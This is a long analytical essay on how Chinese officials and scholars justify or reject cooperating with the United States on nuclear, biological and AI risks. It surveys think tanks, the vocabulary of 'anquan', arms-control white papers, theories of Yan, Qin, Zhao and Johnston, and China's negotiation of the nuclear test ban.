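# How Chinese strategists think about cooperating with rivals on catastrophic technology risks

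## Who speaks for Chinese strategic thought, and in what vocabulary

Since the 1980s Chinese officials and scholars have argued about when their country can safely cooperate with a stronger rival, above all the United States, on technologies that could kill vast numbers of people. They first argued about nuclear weapons, and the debate now includes dangerous pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). Official policy has changed considerably. During the 1990s China signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, all of which it had denounced for years, as Gill and Medeiros recount in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that both countries had the ability and the duty to govern AI well together, according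 to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). How seriously to take such a statement depends on who makes it, to whom, and in what words.

### The people who decide

Final decisions rest with the Communist Party leadership, meaning Xi Jinping, the Politburo and, on military questions, the Central Military Commission. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control does most of the negotiating. The ministry founded it in 1997, when the rest of the bureaucracy was shrinking, and gave it separate divisions for nuclear matters, for chemical and biological ones, and for missiles and conventional arms. The department has since taken on AI as well. Its director-general, Sun Xiaobo, appeared in August 2026 as the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs and spoke for China at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.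 The department posts both texts on one page, *Statements and Documents*. This overlap in responsibilities is one reason to expect nuclear and biological precedents to carry over into talks on AI.

Other agencies also take part in AI talks. Officials from the state planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator joined the AI dialogue with Britain that Sun co-chaired in May 2025, according to the ministry's notice *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China and the United States discussed AI in September 2026 during trade consultations in New York, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

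The People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the nuclear weapons laboratories have technical knowledge that diplomats lack, and an interest in any limit that might bind them. Hsu (1999) called Chinese nuclear organisations "stove-piped", meaning tightly run from top to bottom and largely cut off from one another, and described a reorganisation that was bringing the laboratories and the military's arms control groups into a single PLA department. According to Gill and Medeiros, who drew on interviews, the leadership sided with the Foreign Ministry against the military and the weapons scientists on the test ban. Diplomats had less success with arms sales in the 1980s. China sold Saudi Arabia about 35 medium-range missiles in 1988. A former ministry official later wrote that one division of the Foreign Ministry was negotiating the sale without the knowledge of the American Affairs Department, which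 held a draft of new international guidelines against such exports. When diplomats objected to deals of this kind, officials of one arms-trading firm replied that earning money for China's modernisation "should claim precedence over all others".

Procedures became more formal after that, though outsiders still see little of them. A purge of the military leadership that began in 2023 reached the senior generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026. According to China Leadership Monitor, many theories about the causes circulate because Beijing has released no credible information.

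### The people who advise and argue

A wider circle of scholars writes about cooperation in public. When Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI, the newsletter AI Safety in China collected comments from some of them in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They work at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks; the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS); the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing; and a centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. None of them sets policy, but according to the newsletter they help shape the domestic debate.

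Professors are often the main conduits for policy ideas in China, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association was launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. It gives a platform to Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Other senior scientists run state-backed laboratories. Huang Tiejun, for example, chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many people in this circle also meet Americans in Track II dialogues, which are talks among scholars,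 scientists and former officials who do not formally represent their governments.

### How much a source can bear

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst who has long defended the close reading of official Chinese media, ranks official comment by its issuer's place in the hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) sets out her ranking. An editorial in People's Daily carries the authority of the Party's Central Committee. A commentary in the same paper under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China", carries less authority, and an article by a single scholar carries less still. Global Times, a commercial tabloid that People's Daily owns, has no authority in Miller's scheme, although foreign reporters often quote it. After Trump's phone call with Taiwan's president in 2016, a Global Times editorial said China should plan to take the island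 by force, and a Guardian headline attributed that view to "state media".

A leader's speech carries the most authority, especially when the full text is published. Until 2026 Xi's fullest remarks on AI came in closed Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*. Analysts therefore compare each summary with earlier ones. AI Safety in China points out that one summary mentioned "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems", far more specific wording than the leadership had used in 2018 or 2024. Xi repeated almost the same list at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026). A month later Sun said that the speech had "paramount guiding significance", according to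 the Foreign Ministry's notice *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends* (2026). Officials are expected to follow a phrase once it has moved from a study session into a speech with that status.

White papers give the Chinese government's agreed position, and Beijing writes them largely for foreigners. China's 1995 white paper on arms control was 34 pages long and contained little that was not already public. Gill and Medeiros read it as a gesture to the neighbours, because it appeared about three months after a meeting of Asian and Pacific ministers had encouraged governments to publish statements of defence policy. Not all white papers are so clearly written for foreigners. The 2025 white paper on national security first came out with only a short English abstract, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of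 History*.

A vote records a state's position on a given day, and that position may change when circumstances do. China voted against a General Assembly resolution opposing nuclear testing in December 1995 but signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the next year.

Articles and private remarks need more care. A Chinese-language essay such as *The Theoretical Foundation of the Global Security Initiative*, by Feng, a deputy director at CASS, is written for colleagues and superiors. It shows which arguments an author can fit to official doctrine, in this case that China's own security depends partly on the world's. An article in English is written to persuade foreigners. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation and notes that Beijing has published no clear agenda for the official talks. Xiao Qian is deputy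 director of the Tsinghua centre, so this is informed opinion from someone close to the government, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. Private remarks can be franker than either kind of article but are much harder to check. In October 1997 China assured Washington in writing that it would give Iran no new nuclear assistance. That December a Foreign Ministry official implied to an interviewer that China had kept the option of resuming the trade.

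Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a sensible but partial answer to whether Chinese experts who warn foreigners about AI believe what they say. Prudent experts will not contradict Party guidelines, and some repeat messages that officials have given them. But specialists have considerable freedom to speak where the leadership has not settled its view. Many of their warnings about AI come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no English publicity, so they are unlikely to be meant to deceive foreigners. The essay also acknowledges that some experts may speak up mainly to join a global class of far-sighted technologists, and that Zhang Bo, a founder of the field at Tsinghua, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

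### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection from enemies. In the Shanghai speech, Xi asked about algorithms that take part in decisions, "安全如何保障?" The official English version is "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" Another translation, which the newsletter Sinocism published as *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), has "how is safety to be guaranteed?"

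If *anquan* is translated as "safety", the sentence is about machines that fail or misjudge, a problem that engineers in both countries share and could work on together, while "security" brings to mind hackers, leaks and hostile states, possibly including the United States. The Chinese allows both readings. Another phrase in the speech, 发展和安全并重, means giving equal weight to development and to *anquan*. The official English version, that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", omits the equal weighting.

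Translators cannot rely on a fixed rule to choose between "safety" and "security." China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, used "security" in its own English title for a document on generative AI. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in the United States called it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, because the text deals mostly with accidents and unforeseen faults and little with sabotage.

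"AI safety" also has a political meaning in China. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined Chinese standards that require developers to guard against 31 risks and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Some of the risks match international lists, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. A Chinese company that pledges itself to "AI safety" may therefore have censorship partly in mind, and the organisation warns Western researchers not to treat the shared phrase as a sign of consensus. The warning is fair, but speakers often name the hazard they mean. In Shanghai Xi spoke of loss of control (失控), which in this setting most likely means AI systems that their operators can no longer direct, correct or stop. Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi mentioned that risk as one specific to AI. She adds that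 it remains unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned systems as international AI safety researchers do.

### The doctrine behind the word

Xi gave *anquan* its present scope in April 2014 with the holistic national security outlook, a doctrine that treats political, military, economic, technological, biological and other security as one field under Party leadership. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, counts 20 areas in it. China Daily (2025) reports the official formula, in which the people's security is the ultimate goal and political security is the "fundamental task". Political security means above all the safety of Party rule. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, finds the same priority in practice, along with a preference for prevention and a belief that domestic and foreign threats reinforce each other. Beijing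 can therefore see a foreign government's proposal for inspections or shared data as an opening for outside influence, even when Washington sees it as a technical request.

CSIS's *Ideological Security as National Security* explains that the outlook also ties security to growth, which older thinking kept separate. Officials express this link with the phrase "development and security", which took years to win acceptance. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security* traces how the phrase first appeared only in security documents, while Xi sometimes went back to the old slogans about growth. The phrase now appears in his speeches on AI, and it sets a condition on cooperation, because a safeguard that protects people by holding back Chinese industry provides security without development.

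Chinese officials use the same doctrine against American export controls. Xi asked countries in Shanghai to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This sounds inconsistent, since his own doctrine covers 20 areas. To the extent that the Chinese government (2025) addresses this, it objects to coercing other countries in the name of security. On that view, a country may define security broadly for use at home.

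### Terms from arms control

*Arms control* means agreed limits on the number or type of weapons, or on how states may test and use them. *Verification* means checking, by inspection, monitoring or data exchange, that a party keeps an agreement. *Transparency* means disclosing forces, facilities or plans. Western governments tend to assume that transparency calms suspicion. Chinese writers often separate openness about intentions from openness about capabilities, and stress that disclosure can be destabilising. Sha Zukang, who became the first head of the arms control department, called absolute military transparency "impossible".

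A *confidence-building measure* is a modest step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misreading without limiting any weapon. Such steps are easy to agree on and to stop. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing's first cuts included port visits and officer exchanges. *Linkage* means making cooperation on one issue depend on conduct in another. China stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register in the late 1990s, saying that the United States had listed its exports to Taiwan there.

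### Testing for legitimacy

For the nuclear, biological and AI cases, cooperation counts as legitimate when Chinese officials accept it, or influential scholars defend it, as compatible with China's security, equal status and right to develop. The relevant evidence in each case is what the other side offered, what China accepted or refused, which reasons Chinese officials and scholars gave, and whether the arrangement lasted once relations soured. The offer comes first because a government may refuse poor terms without rejecting cooperation itself. Acceptance is better evidence than praise, particularly when China has to give something up. Even if insincere, the reasons show what a speaker expected colleagues and superiors to find respectable.

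None of this reveals private belief. A government may accept a safety measure because its leaders fear the hazard or because they want a say in international discussions, and the public record can look the same in both cases. Singer and colleagues suggest that several of the AI safety association's experts seem truly worried about catastrophe, but that the state probably supports the association more because it wants to take part in global discussions. Refusals are just as hard to interpret, since a negotiator may be defending a principle or waiting for better terms.

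## How Chinese scholars and officials justify or reject cooperation with a stronger rival

International relations theorists, arms control specialists and the Chinese government have all published views on when China should cooperate with a stronger power. The theorists write about rivals in general and draw on ancient Chinese thought. The specialists write about nuclear weapons, often after years of meetings with Americans. The government gives its fullest account in three white papers on arms control, published in 1995, 2005 and 2025.

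### Theories of how a rising China should treat its rivals

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University calls his theory moral realism. Like other realists, he assumes that states compete for power. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), he adds that whether a state overtakes its rivals depends largely on the quality of its political leadership. By morality he means the conduct of governments, above all whether they keep their promises. Governments that keep them win followers, who are a source of power. He uses the ancient Chinese term *wang*, or humane authority, for a leading state that obeys international norms. A hegemon, by contrast, keeps its promises to its allies but not to its enemies.

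Yan expects little friendship between China and the United States. In *The Instability of China–US Relations* (2010), he argued that the two governments were pretending to be friends although they had more conflicting interests than shared ones. Each expected support that the other had no reason to give, so relations kept swinging between warmth and quarrels. He advised both to expect less and to practise preventive cooperation, which means taking joint steps to stop conflicting interests from turning into clashes. In *Strategic Cooperation without Mutual Trust* (2013), he argued that trust usually results from long cooperation and need not come first. Xiao Qian argued much the same about AI safety in 2026. On this view, a hotline to an enemy makes sense, and so does any agreement that both sides would keep out of self-interest.

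Qin Yaqing, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, argues in *A Relational Theory of World Politics* (2018) that a state's interests, and even its identity, depend on whom it is dealing with. Much Western theory instead treats states as separate actors that know their interests before they meet. Qin also draws on a Confucian way of reasoning in which opposites such as yin and yang complete each other, so that two states in conflict can manage their differences and perhaps outgrow them. He thinks governing well means tending relationships as well as enforcing rules. Since rules have little force between governments on bad terms, his theory suggests repairing the relationship before drafting an agreement. The theory is weaker on cheating, because if one government hides a weapons programme, the other's goodwill will not reveal it.

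Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at CASS, objects to the system of states. His book *The Tianxia System* (2005) is named after *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", and draws on the Zhou dynasty of about three thousand years ago. He imagines a political order that covers the whole world and therefore has no outsiders. Its members would reduce their hostility to one another before pursuing their own gains. Zhao also proposes a stricter standard for a fair bargain than the economists' Pareto improvement, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. Under what he calls Confucian improvement, each party gains if and only if the other does. An agreement that made Americans safer and left China no better or worse off would be a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one. The political scientist William Callahan objected in 2008 that *tianxia* would replace American dominance with a new hierarchy under China.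 Zhao also says little about how two armed rivals could move from the present system to his.

### Johnston's hard realism and the replies to it

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, doubts that Confucian ideas of harmony ever governed Chinese strategy. For *Cultural Realism* (1995), he read the Seven Military Classics, the standard texts of imperial military education, and the policy debates of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) about its wars with the Mongols. He found two sets of ideas in them. The Confucian set holds that good government wins enemies over and that force is a last resort, but officials used it mainly to justify decisions. The other set, which Johnston called *parabellum* after the Latin advice to prepare for war if you want peace, treats conflict as constant, the enemy's gain as one's own loss, and force as effective. Ming behaviour matched *parabellum*,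 since the dynasty tended to attack when it was strong and to defend or accommodate when it was weak. Johnston later found similar reasoning in Mao's China. If he is right, China cooperates with a stronger rival to gain time, and may stop cooperating once it is no longer weaker.

Critics dispute different parts of Johnston's thesis. In *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2007), Huiyun Feng analyses the public statements of communist-era leaders and judges their beliefs mostly defensive. This is weak evidence against Johnston, because he expects leaders to sound Confucian in public. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), David Kang points to the long periods of peace between China and settled neighbours such as Korea, which a study of the Mongol wars would leave out. In *Harmony and War* (2011), Yuan-kang Wang accepts much of Johnston's description of Chinese behaviour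 but rejects the cultural cause. He argues that Chinese dynasties attacked when they were strong because states generally do.

Andrew Scobell's reply, in *China's Use of Military Force* (2003), is the most helpful for reading official documents. He argues that Chinese leaders sincerely believe their country fights only in self-defence, and that this belief lets them regard almost any use of force as defensive. Johnston himself later found, in *Social States* (2008), that Chinese diplomats had sometimes accepted commitments that did not increase China's power, notably the nuclear test ban, partly out of concern for its image.

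### Li Bin on different ways of thinking about danger

Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua, told an audience in Washington in 2016 that nuclear dialogues between China and the United States were "difficult and inefficient", according to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016). He attributed this partly to differences in how Americans and Chinese think about nuclear weapons. Those differences stem partly from military strength and geography, but also from the nuclear philosophy each country developed over many years of making policy, according to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016).

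In Li's account, American analysts look for threats, meaning enemies with both the intention and the means to do harm. Chinese analysts look more broadly for challenges, meaning any situation that could harm the country, whether or not anyone intends it. Falling behind in technology is among the gravest challenges, as in the common Chinese saying that the backward get beaten. China therefore developed a neutron bomb but never deployed it, because its main aim was to master the technology. Americans who see such research may infer that China plans to use the results, while Chinese who hear a proposal to stop research may take it as a demand that China stay behind.

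Differences in vocabulary also cause misunderstanding. *Weishe* (威慑), the usual Chinese word for deterrence, can also cover coercion, so American talk of deterrence may sound more threatening in Beijing than intended. China led the five recognised nuclear powers in compiling a glossary of nuclear terms, which has gone through two editions. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), summarising Li's project, called such glossaries a useful first step but said they cannot remove misunderstandings rooted in different beliefs. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, advises giving up attempts to convert the other side and looking for small steps that each side finds useful for its own reasons.

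### The arms control trap

Many Chinese strategists are reluctant to cooperate because they expect the weaker party to lose. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021), which draws on a decade of Chinese assessments, found that many strategists regard American proposals as a trap. They believe an agreement would lock in American nuclear superiority, weaken China's ability to retaliate and give Washington the moral high ground. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative military text, called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese observers dismissed Barack Obama's vision of a world without nuclear weapons as "hollow talk". When Trump withdrew from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in PLA Daily that the decision was "entirely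 logical" because, in his view, the United States keeps only the treaties that serve its interests.

Fear of disclosure is part of this. A country with a small arsenal relies on hiding it for protection, and declarations or inspections could help an attacker find the missiles.

In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu Riqiang (2025) of Tsinghua traces the suspicion to China's Cold War history and objects to treating the Soviet-American experience as universal. Washington and Moscow each feared a surprise attack by an equal, so hotlines and launch notifications served both. China was very weak when it faced American nuclear threats in the 1950s and a Soviet one in 1969. Its leaders also saw both superpowers promote limits on testing after conducting many tests themselves. As a result, China has traditionally put building weapons and keeping them secret ahead of reassuring others.

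In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025) calls on Beijing to change this tradition and accept that nuclear powers share an interest in preventing war and arms races. He has also made the case to Chinese readers in a Chinese-language article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, which draws lessons for Beijing from the Soviet-American talks. But he thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to agree until they believe that their forces can survive a first strike, and that Washington should help by restraining its weapons programmes and accepting that each country can devastate the other. He thinks public pressure only confirms the idea that cooperation is a trap. In 2020, while Washington was trying to bring China into talks, Trump's arms control envoy said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion".

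The suspicion is partly fair. Hiim and Trøan call it overly cynical, but they also found that American officials had made few specific proposals that might suit China. The suspicion is also convenient for the PLA, because it makes secrecy and expansion look prudent. Wu's readiness to reconsider may not be typical. An interviewee in The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020) described China's geopolitical strategists as largely unfamiliar with arms control and deeply sceptical of it.

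### Tong Zhao on the politics behind the build-up

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who worked with Li Bin on the 2016 volume, puts more weight on politics. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) doubts the usual explanation for why China built three large fields of missile silos within a few years, which is that it needs more missiles to get past American defences. China did not expand its forces significantly after Ronald Reagan launched a missile defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002, and American improvements since then have been gradual. Fixed silos are also a costly way to counter missile defence compared with decoys or manoeuvrable missiles. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts were still arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible.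 Chinese state media then dismissed the silos as windmills, although the government had every reason to blame American weapons if those were the cause.

The historical argument is the weakest of these, because China was too poor in 1983 and 2002 to respond as it can now. The experts' surprise is harder to dismiss.

Tong Zhao attributes this to the political benefits Chinese leaders expect from nuclear weapons. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not have had its international standing without them, and Xi Jinping called them a "strategic pillar" of great power status in 2016. Leaders also hope that a larger arsenal will persuade a "strong enemy", their usual term for the United States, to live peacefully with a China under Party rule. Zhao adds that Chinese and American officials mean different things by strategic stability. Many Chinese nuclear experts accept the Western definition,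 that neither side can disarm the other, but Chinese leaders mean a steady relationship in which Washington respects China's political system and core interests. Chinese officials therefore want to resolve political issues before they discuss nuclear weapons.

Each account implies a different route to cooperation. If Li is right, patient discussion of concepts should help regardless of the balance of forces. Wu expects China to become more willing to cooperate as its weapons become harder to destroy, provided that Washington shows restraint. On Tong Zhao's account, more missiles will not persuade Beijing to negotiate, because its leaders want political acceptance above all. Clarke (2025), of the University of Technology Sydney, suggests that Beijing may consider arms control only once its arsenal at least equals America's. Events have not yet shown which account is right. By the estimates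 Wu cites, China's stockpile more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, yet experts in The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) still saw little chance of talks in the short term. However, Wu's prediction remains untested because Washington has not shown the restraint he asks for.

### Three white papers, thirty years apart

The State Council Information Office, which publishes white papers for the cabinet, issued *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* in November 2025. It follows *China: Arms Control and Disarmament* (1995) and *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005). The three papers state nearly the same main principles but differ in tone and in the range of subjects they cover.

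| Subject | 1995 | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who disarms first | "The big powers" with the largest arsenals | "The two countries" with the largest nuclear arsenals | "Countries" with the largest nuclear arsenals; the rest join talks "when conditions are ripe" |
| Security during disarmament | No nation's security may suffer at any stage | "Undiminished security for all" | "Undiminished security for all" |
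| Forum | UN Charter principles, equal participation | "Central role of the UN" | UN at the core; no attempts "to replace the UN platform" |
| Technology controls | Must not harm developing countries | Balance with peaceful uses | Must not become "a tool for decoupling" |
| Usual term for the United States as a danger | Grouped with "the major nuclear powers" | "Relevant countries" | "A certain country" |
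| AI | Absent | Absent | A section on military uses |

"Undiminished security" means that no step towards disarmament may leave any state less safe than before. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on the phrase in 2000, so it isn't specifically Chinese. It resembles the economists' test more than Zhao Tingyang's, since it requires only that nobody lose. In practice it gives each government something close to a veto, because each judges its own security. China can reject equal ceilings on warheads, for example, by arguing that American missile defences might stop any Chinese missiles that survived a first strike.

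China's demand that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals make cuts first predates the white papers. At a UN session on disarmament in 1978, it asked the two superpowers to take the lead. In 2025 the government called for their cuts to be "drastic and substantive", verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. The official English text of the 2005 white paper refers to two countries with the largest arsenals, while the 2025 text gives no number. The difference has no effect for now, because China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but it could matter if the gap closed.

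The government writes in the 2025 paper that each state should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily, and that transparency about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value. It gives its pledge of no first use as the best example. It also argues that "there are no measures to reduce nuclear risks that can be universally applied", and accuses others of creating crises while calling for risk reduction. Yet China accepts close inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors had visited Chinese sites 95 times by June 2005 and 701 times by the end of 2024. That treaty applies the same rules to all its members, and China says it has no chemical weapons, so the inspectors examine factories, not weapons that China relies on for deterrence.

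China gains practical advantages by insisting on the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council, and in the General Assembly it can win support from developing countries that resent Western export controls. In 2021 China and like-minded states put forward a General Assembly resolution on the right to peaceful uses of technology, and the Assembly adopted later versions at two further sessions. The Chinese government had already objected in 1995 to "discriminative" controls aimed at developing countries. In a 2025 paper it criticised the policy of a "small yard with high fences", the Biden administration's name for tight controls on a narrow range of advanced technology, but reported China's own Export Control Law with approval. Beijing therefore objects to export controls that it considers discriminatory or abusive, rather than to all of them, and it gives no neutral test for telling these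 from legitimate ones.

Two of Xi's slogans frame the newest paper. A "community with a shared future for humanity" is his general description of the world order China wants. He took up the phrase early in his rule, and it entered the preamble of China's constitution in 2018. The Global Security Initiative, which he announced in 2022, applies the idea in calling for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security. Both rest on the claim that security is indivisible, meaning that no state should make itself safer at another's expense. That claim supports cooperation against shared dangers, but it also lets Beijing condemn American alliances, missile defences and missile deployments in Asia, on the grounds that each protects some countries by exposing others.

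### The passages on AI

The white paper's section on AI deals with military uses. The Chinese government calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" applications and gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. It wants humans to take ultimate responsibility and keep all relevant weapons systems under their control. It also calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to act prudently. At home it favours quality control, a system for responding to risks, and measures against proliferation. It promises not to join an AI arms race and says in the same sentence that it will go on developing the military uses of AI. It also wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", which most likely refers to American export controls, among other things.

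Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, attributes the new interest to "cross-domain entanglement". New technologies blur the line between older and newer kinds of warfare, so an attack on satellites, for example, might also blind a country's nuclear warning system. However, the government proposes no way to check what any state does with military AI. It lists older nuclear statements with Washington but doesn't mention the understanding on human control over nuclear launch that Xi and Joe Biden had reached a year earlier. It also devotes no section to civilian systems that might escape human control.

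### Critics and defenders of the 2025 paper

Outside analysts mostly object to what the government left out. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds little explanation of the nuclear build-up and notes that Beijing has used the formula about "special and primary" responsibility to avoid serious talks. Alessandro Pascolini's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, points out that nobody can verify a pledge of no first use and that the government gives no reason for failing to ratify the test ban treaty. It also observes that China complains about American intermediate-range missiles while deploying many of its own.

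In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) compares all three papers and expects China to be assertive about rules for new technologies while resisting any cap on its nuclear forces. She also reports that Guo Xiaobing, an arms-control specialist at CICIR, said the government published the paper because the arms-control system faces "serious challenges", including the collapse of two missile treaties and the spread of American missile defences. Other Chinese commentators presented advance notice of missile launches as proof of unusual openness.

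Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, is more sympathetic. He argues that greater openness about the arsenal was never likely and might even have been a bad sign, since secrecy protects a force that China intends only for retaliation. He also takes seriously the Chinese view that preventing a crisis matters more than managing one. American officials want guardrails first, hoping these will improve relations, whereas Chinese officials want to improve relations so that crises do not arise.

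Rust's defence of secrecy is sound for a small arsenal but weakens as the arsenal grows. The two governments could work on preventing crises while preparing to manage them, so the Chinese preference for prevention doesn't justify delaying a hotline.

### Which ideas reach policy

The specialists' ideas appear in official policy far more clearly than the theorists' do. The fear of a trap, the reliance on secrecy and the demand that stronger states move first all have close counterparts in the white papers or in military texts. This doesn't prove that scholars persuaded officials, since Wu set out to describe an existing tradition. Scholars may even have lost influence. Tong Zhao argues that Xi's consolidation of power has sidelined traditional nuclear experts and given the military more freedom. If so, Li Bin's account of Chinese nuclear thinking may fit his fellow experts better than the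 people who ordered the missile silos.

The more ambitious theories are harder to detect in official positions. The idea of a shared future for humanity resembles *tianxia*, but in the 2025 paper the government also extends state sovereignty to the internet, which is hard to reconcile with the *tianxia* idea of a world with no outside. The preference for repairing relationships before making rules resembles Qin's theory, though a weaker power might well prefer that order without his influence. Yan's concept of preventive cooperation describes hotlines and launch notifications well. However, officials defend such measures as ways to build mutual trust, which Yan thinks cooperation doesn't require.

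### Conditions for the cases to test

Several conditions for acceptable cooperation recur in these texts. Each is stated here as a claim, with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

- China accepts limits only if they leave its security, and above all its ability to retaliate, undiminished. A limit that cost China a capability it wanted would count against this.
- The stronger party must move first or give up more. Equal duties for unequal forces, if China accepted them, would be a counterexample.
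- Rules should bind all states and come from a forum where China has an equal voice. A lasting agreement with Washington alone would weaken this claim.
- Safety measures must not hold back China's technology, and they are more welcome if they bring knowledge or equipment. The claim fails if China refuses such help for no political or security reason, or accepts restrictions without compensation.
- China discloses intentions more readily than capabilities, and admits inspectors mainly where they cannot expose its deterrent. Openness about weapons or military research would count against this.
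- Cooperation depends on the wider political relationship. Any arrangement that kept working through a serious quarrel would be evidence to the contrary.
- China becomes readier to reduce risks as it grows stronger. Wu hopes so, while Tong Zhao's account gives reason to doubt it, and the cases from the 1990s to 2026 allow a rough comparison.

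## The nuclear test ban: accepting a limit that cost China something

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. It was the first important disarmament treaty that China helped to negotiate from beginning to end, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which summarises a Chinese account for CISAC, a Stanford research centre. Talks ran from January 1994 to August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature, but has never ratified it.

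### What the ban froze

China had conducted 45 nuclear tests by then, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). The United States had conducted more than 1,000, which is over twenty times as many and more than half of the world total of about 2,000 given in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

China's State Council Information Office presents the country's 45 tests as restraint and says that China has tested less than any other nuclear-weapon state. However, Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, said in Heilmann's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that Britain had also conducted 45. The small number of tests also left Chinese designers with less data for checking computer simulations than a laboratory with a thousand results, and a ban would make that gap permanent. In November 1995, while the talks were still under way,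 the United States announced a series of subcritical tests, which the treaty permits. These tests use plutonium but stop short of a chain reaction.

Johnson (2009) judges in *Unfinished Business*, the fullest history of the talks, that freezing such differences was "undoubtedly useful" to the United States. She reported from Geneva throughout and campaigned for a ban, so she is not a neutral source, but American experts reason the same way. In 2025 they warned that new American tests would lead other countries to test and so catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*).

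Under the test ban, China accepted the same duty as the United States, a rival with a far longer testing record. This counts against the claim that China insists on the stronger party giving up more. The counterexample is imperfect, because the United States had moved first by stopping its tests in 1992.

### What China asked for

China first bargained over the treaty's timing. In October 1993 it promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996", and its diplomats often repeated the date to make clear that they also meant no earlier. Meanwhile, China conducted about two nuclear tests a year.

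China took the strictest public position of the five nuclear powers on what size of explosion to ban. The United States wanted to permit yields equivalent to up to 1.8 kilograms of explosive, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China refused to name a figure and asked for a ban on any weapon test that releases nuclear energy. It feared that states with better laboratories would use any loophole to improve their weapons. Diplomats nonetheless understood that if there had to be a threshold, China would want a high one, perhaps 500 tonnes. France and the United States accepted a limit of zero in August 1995, which became the rule.

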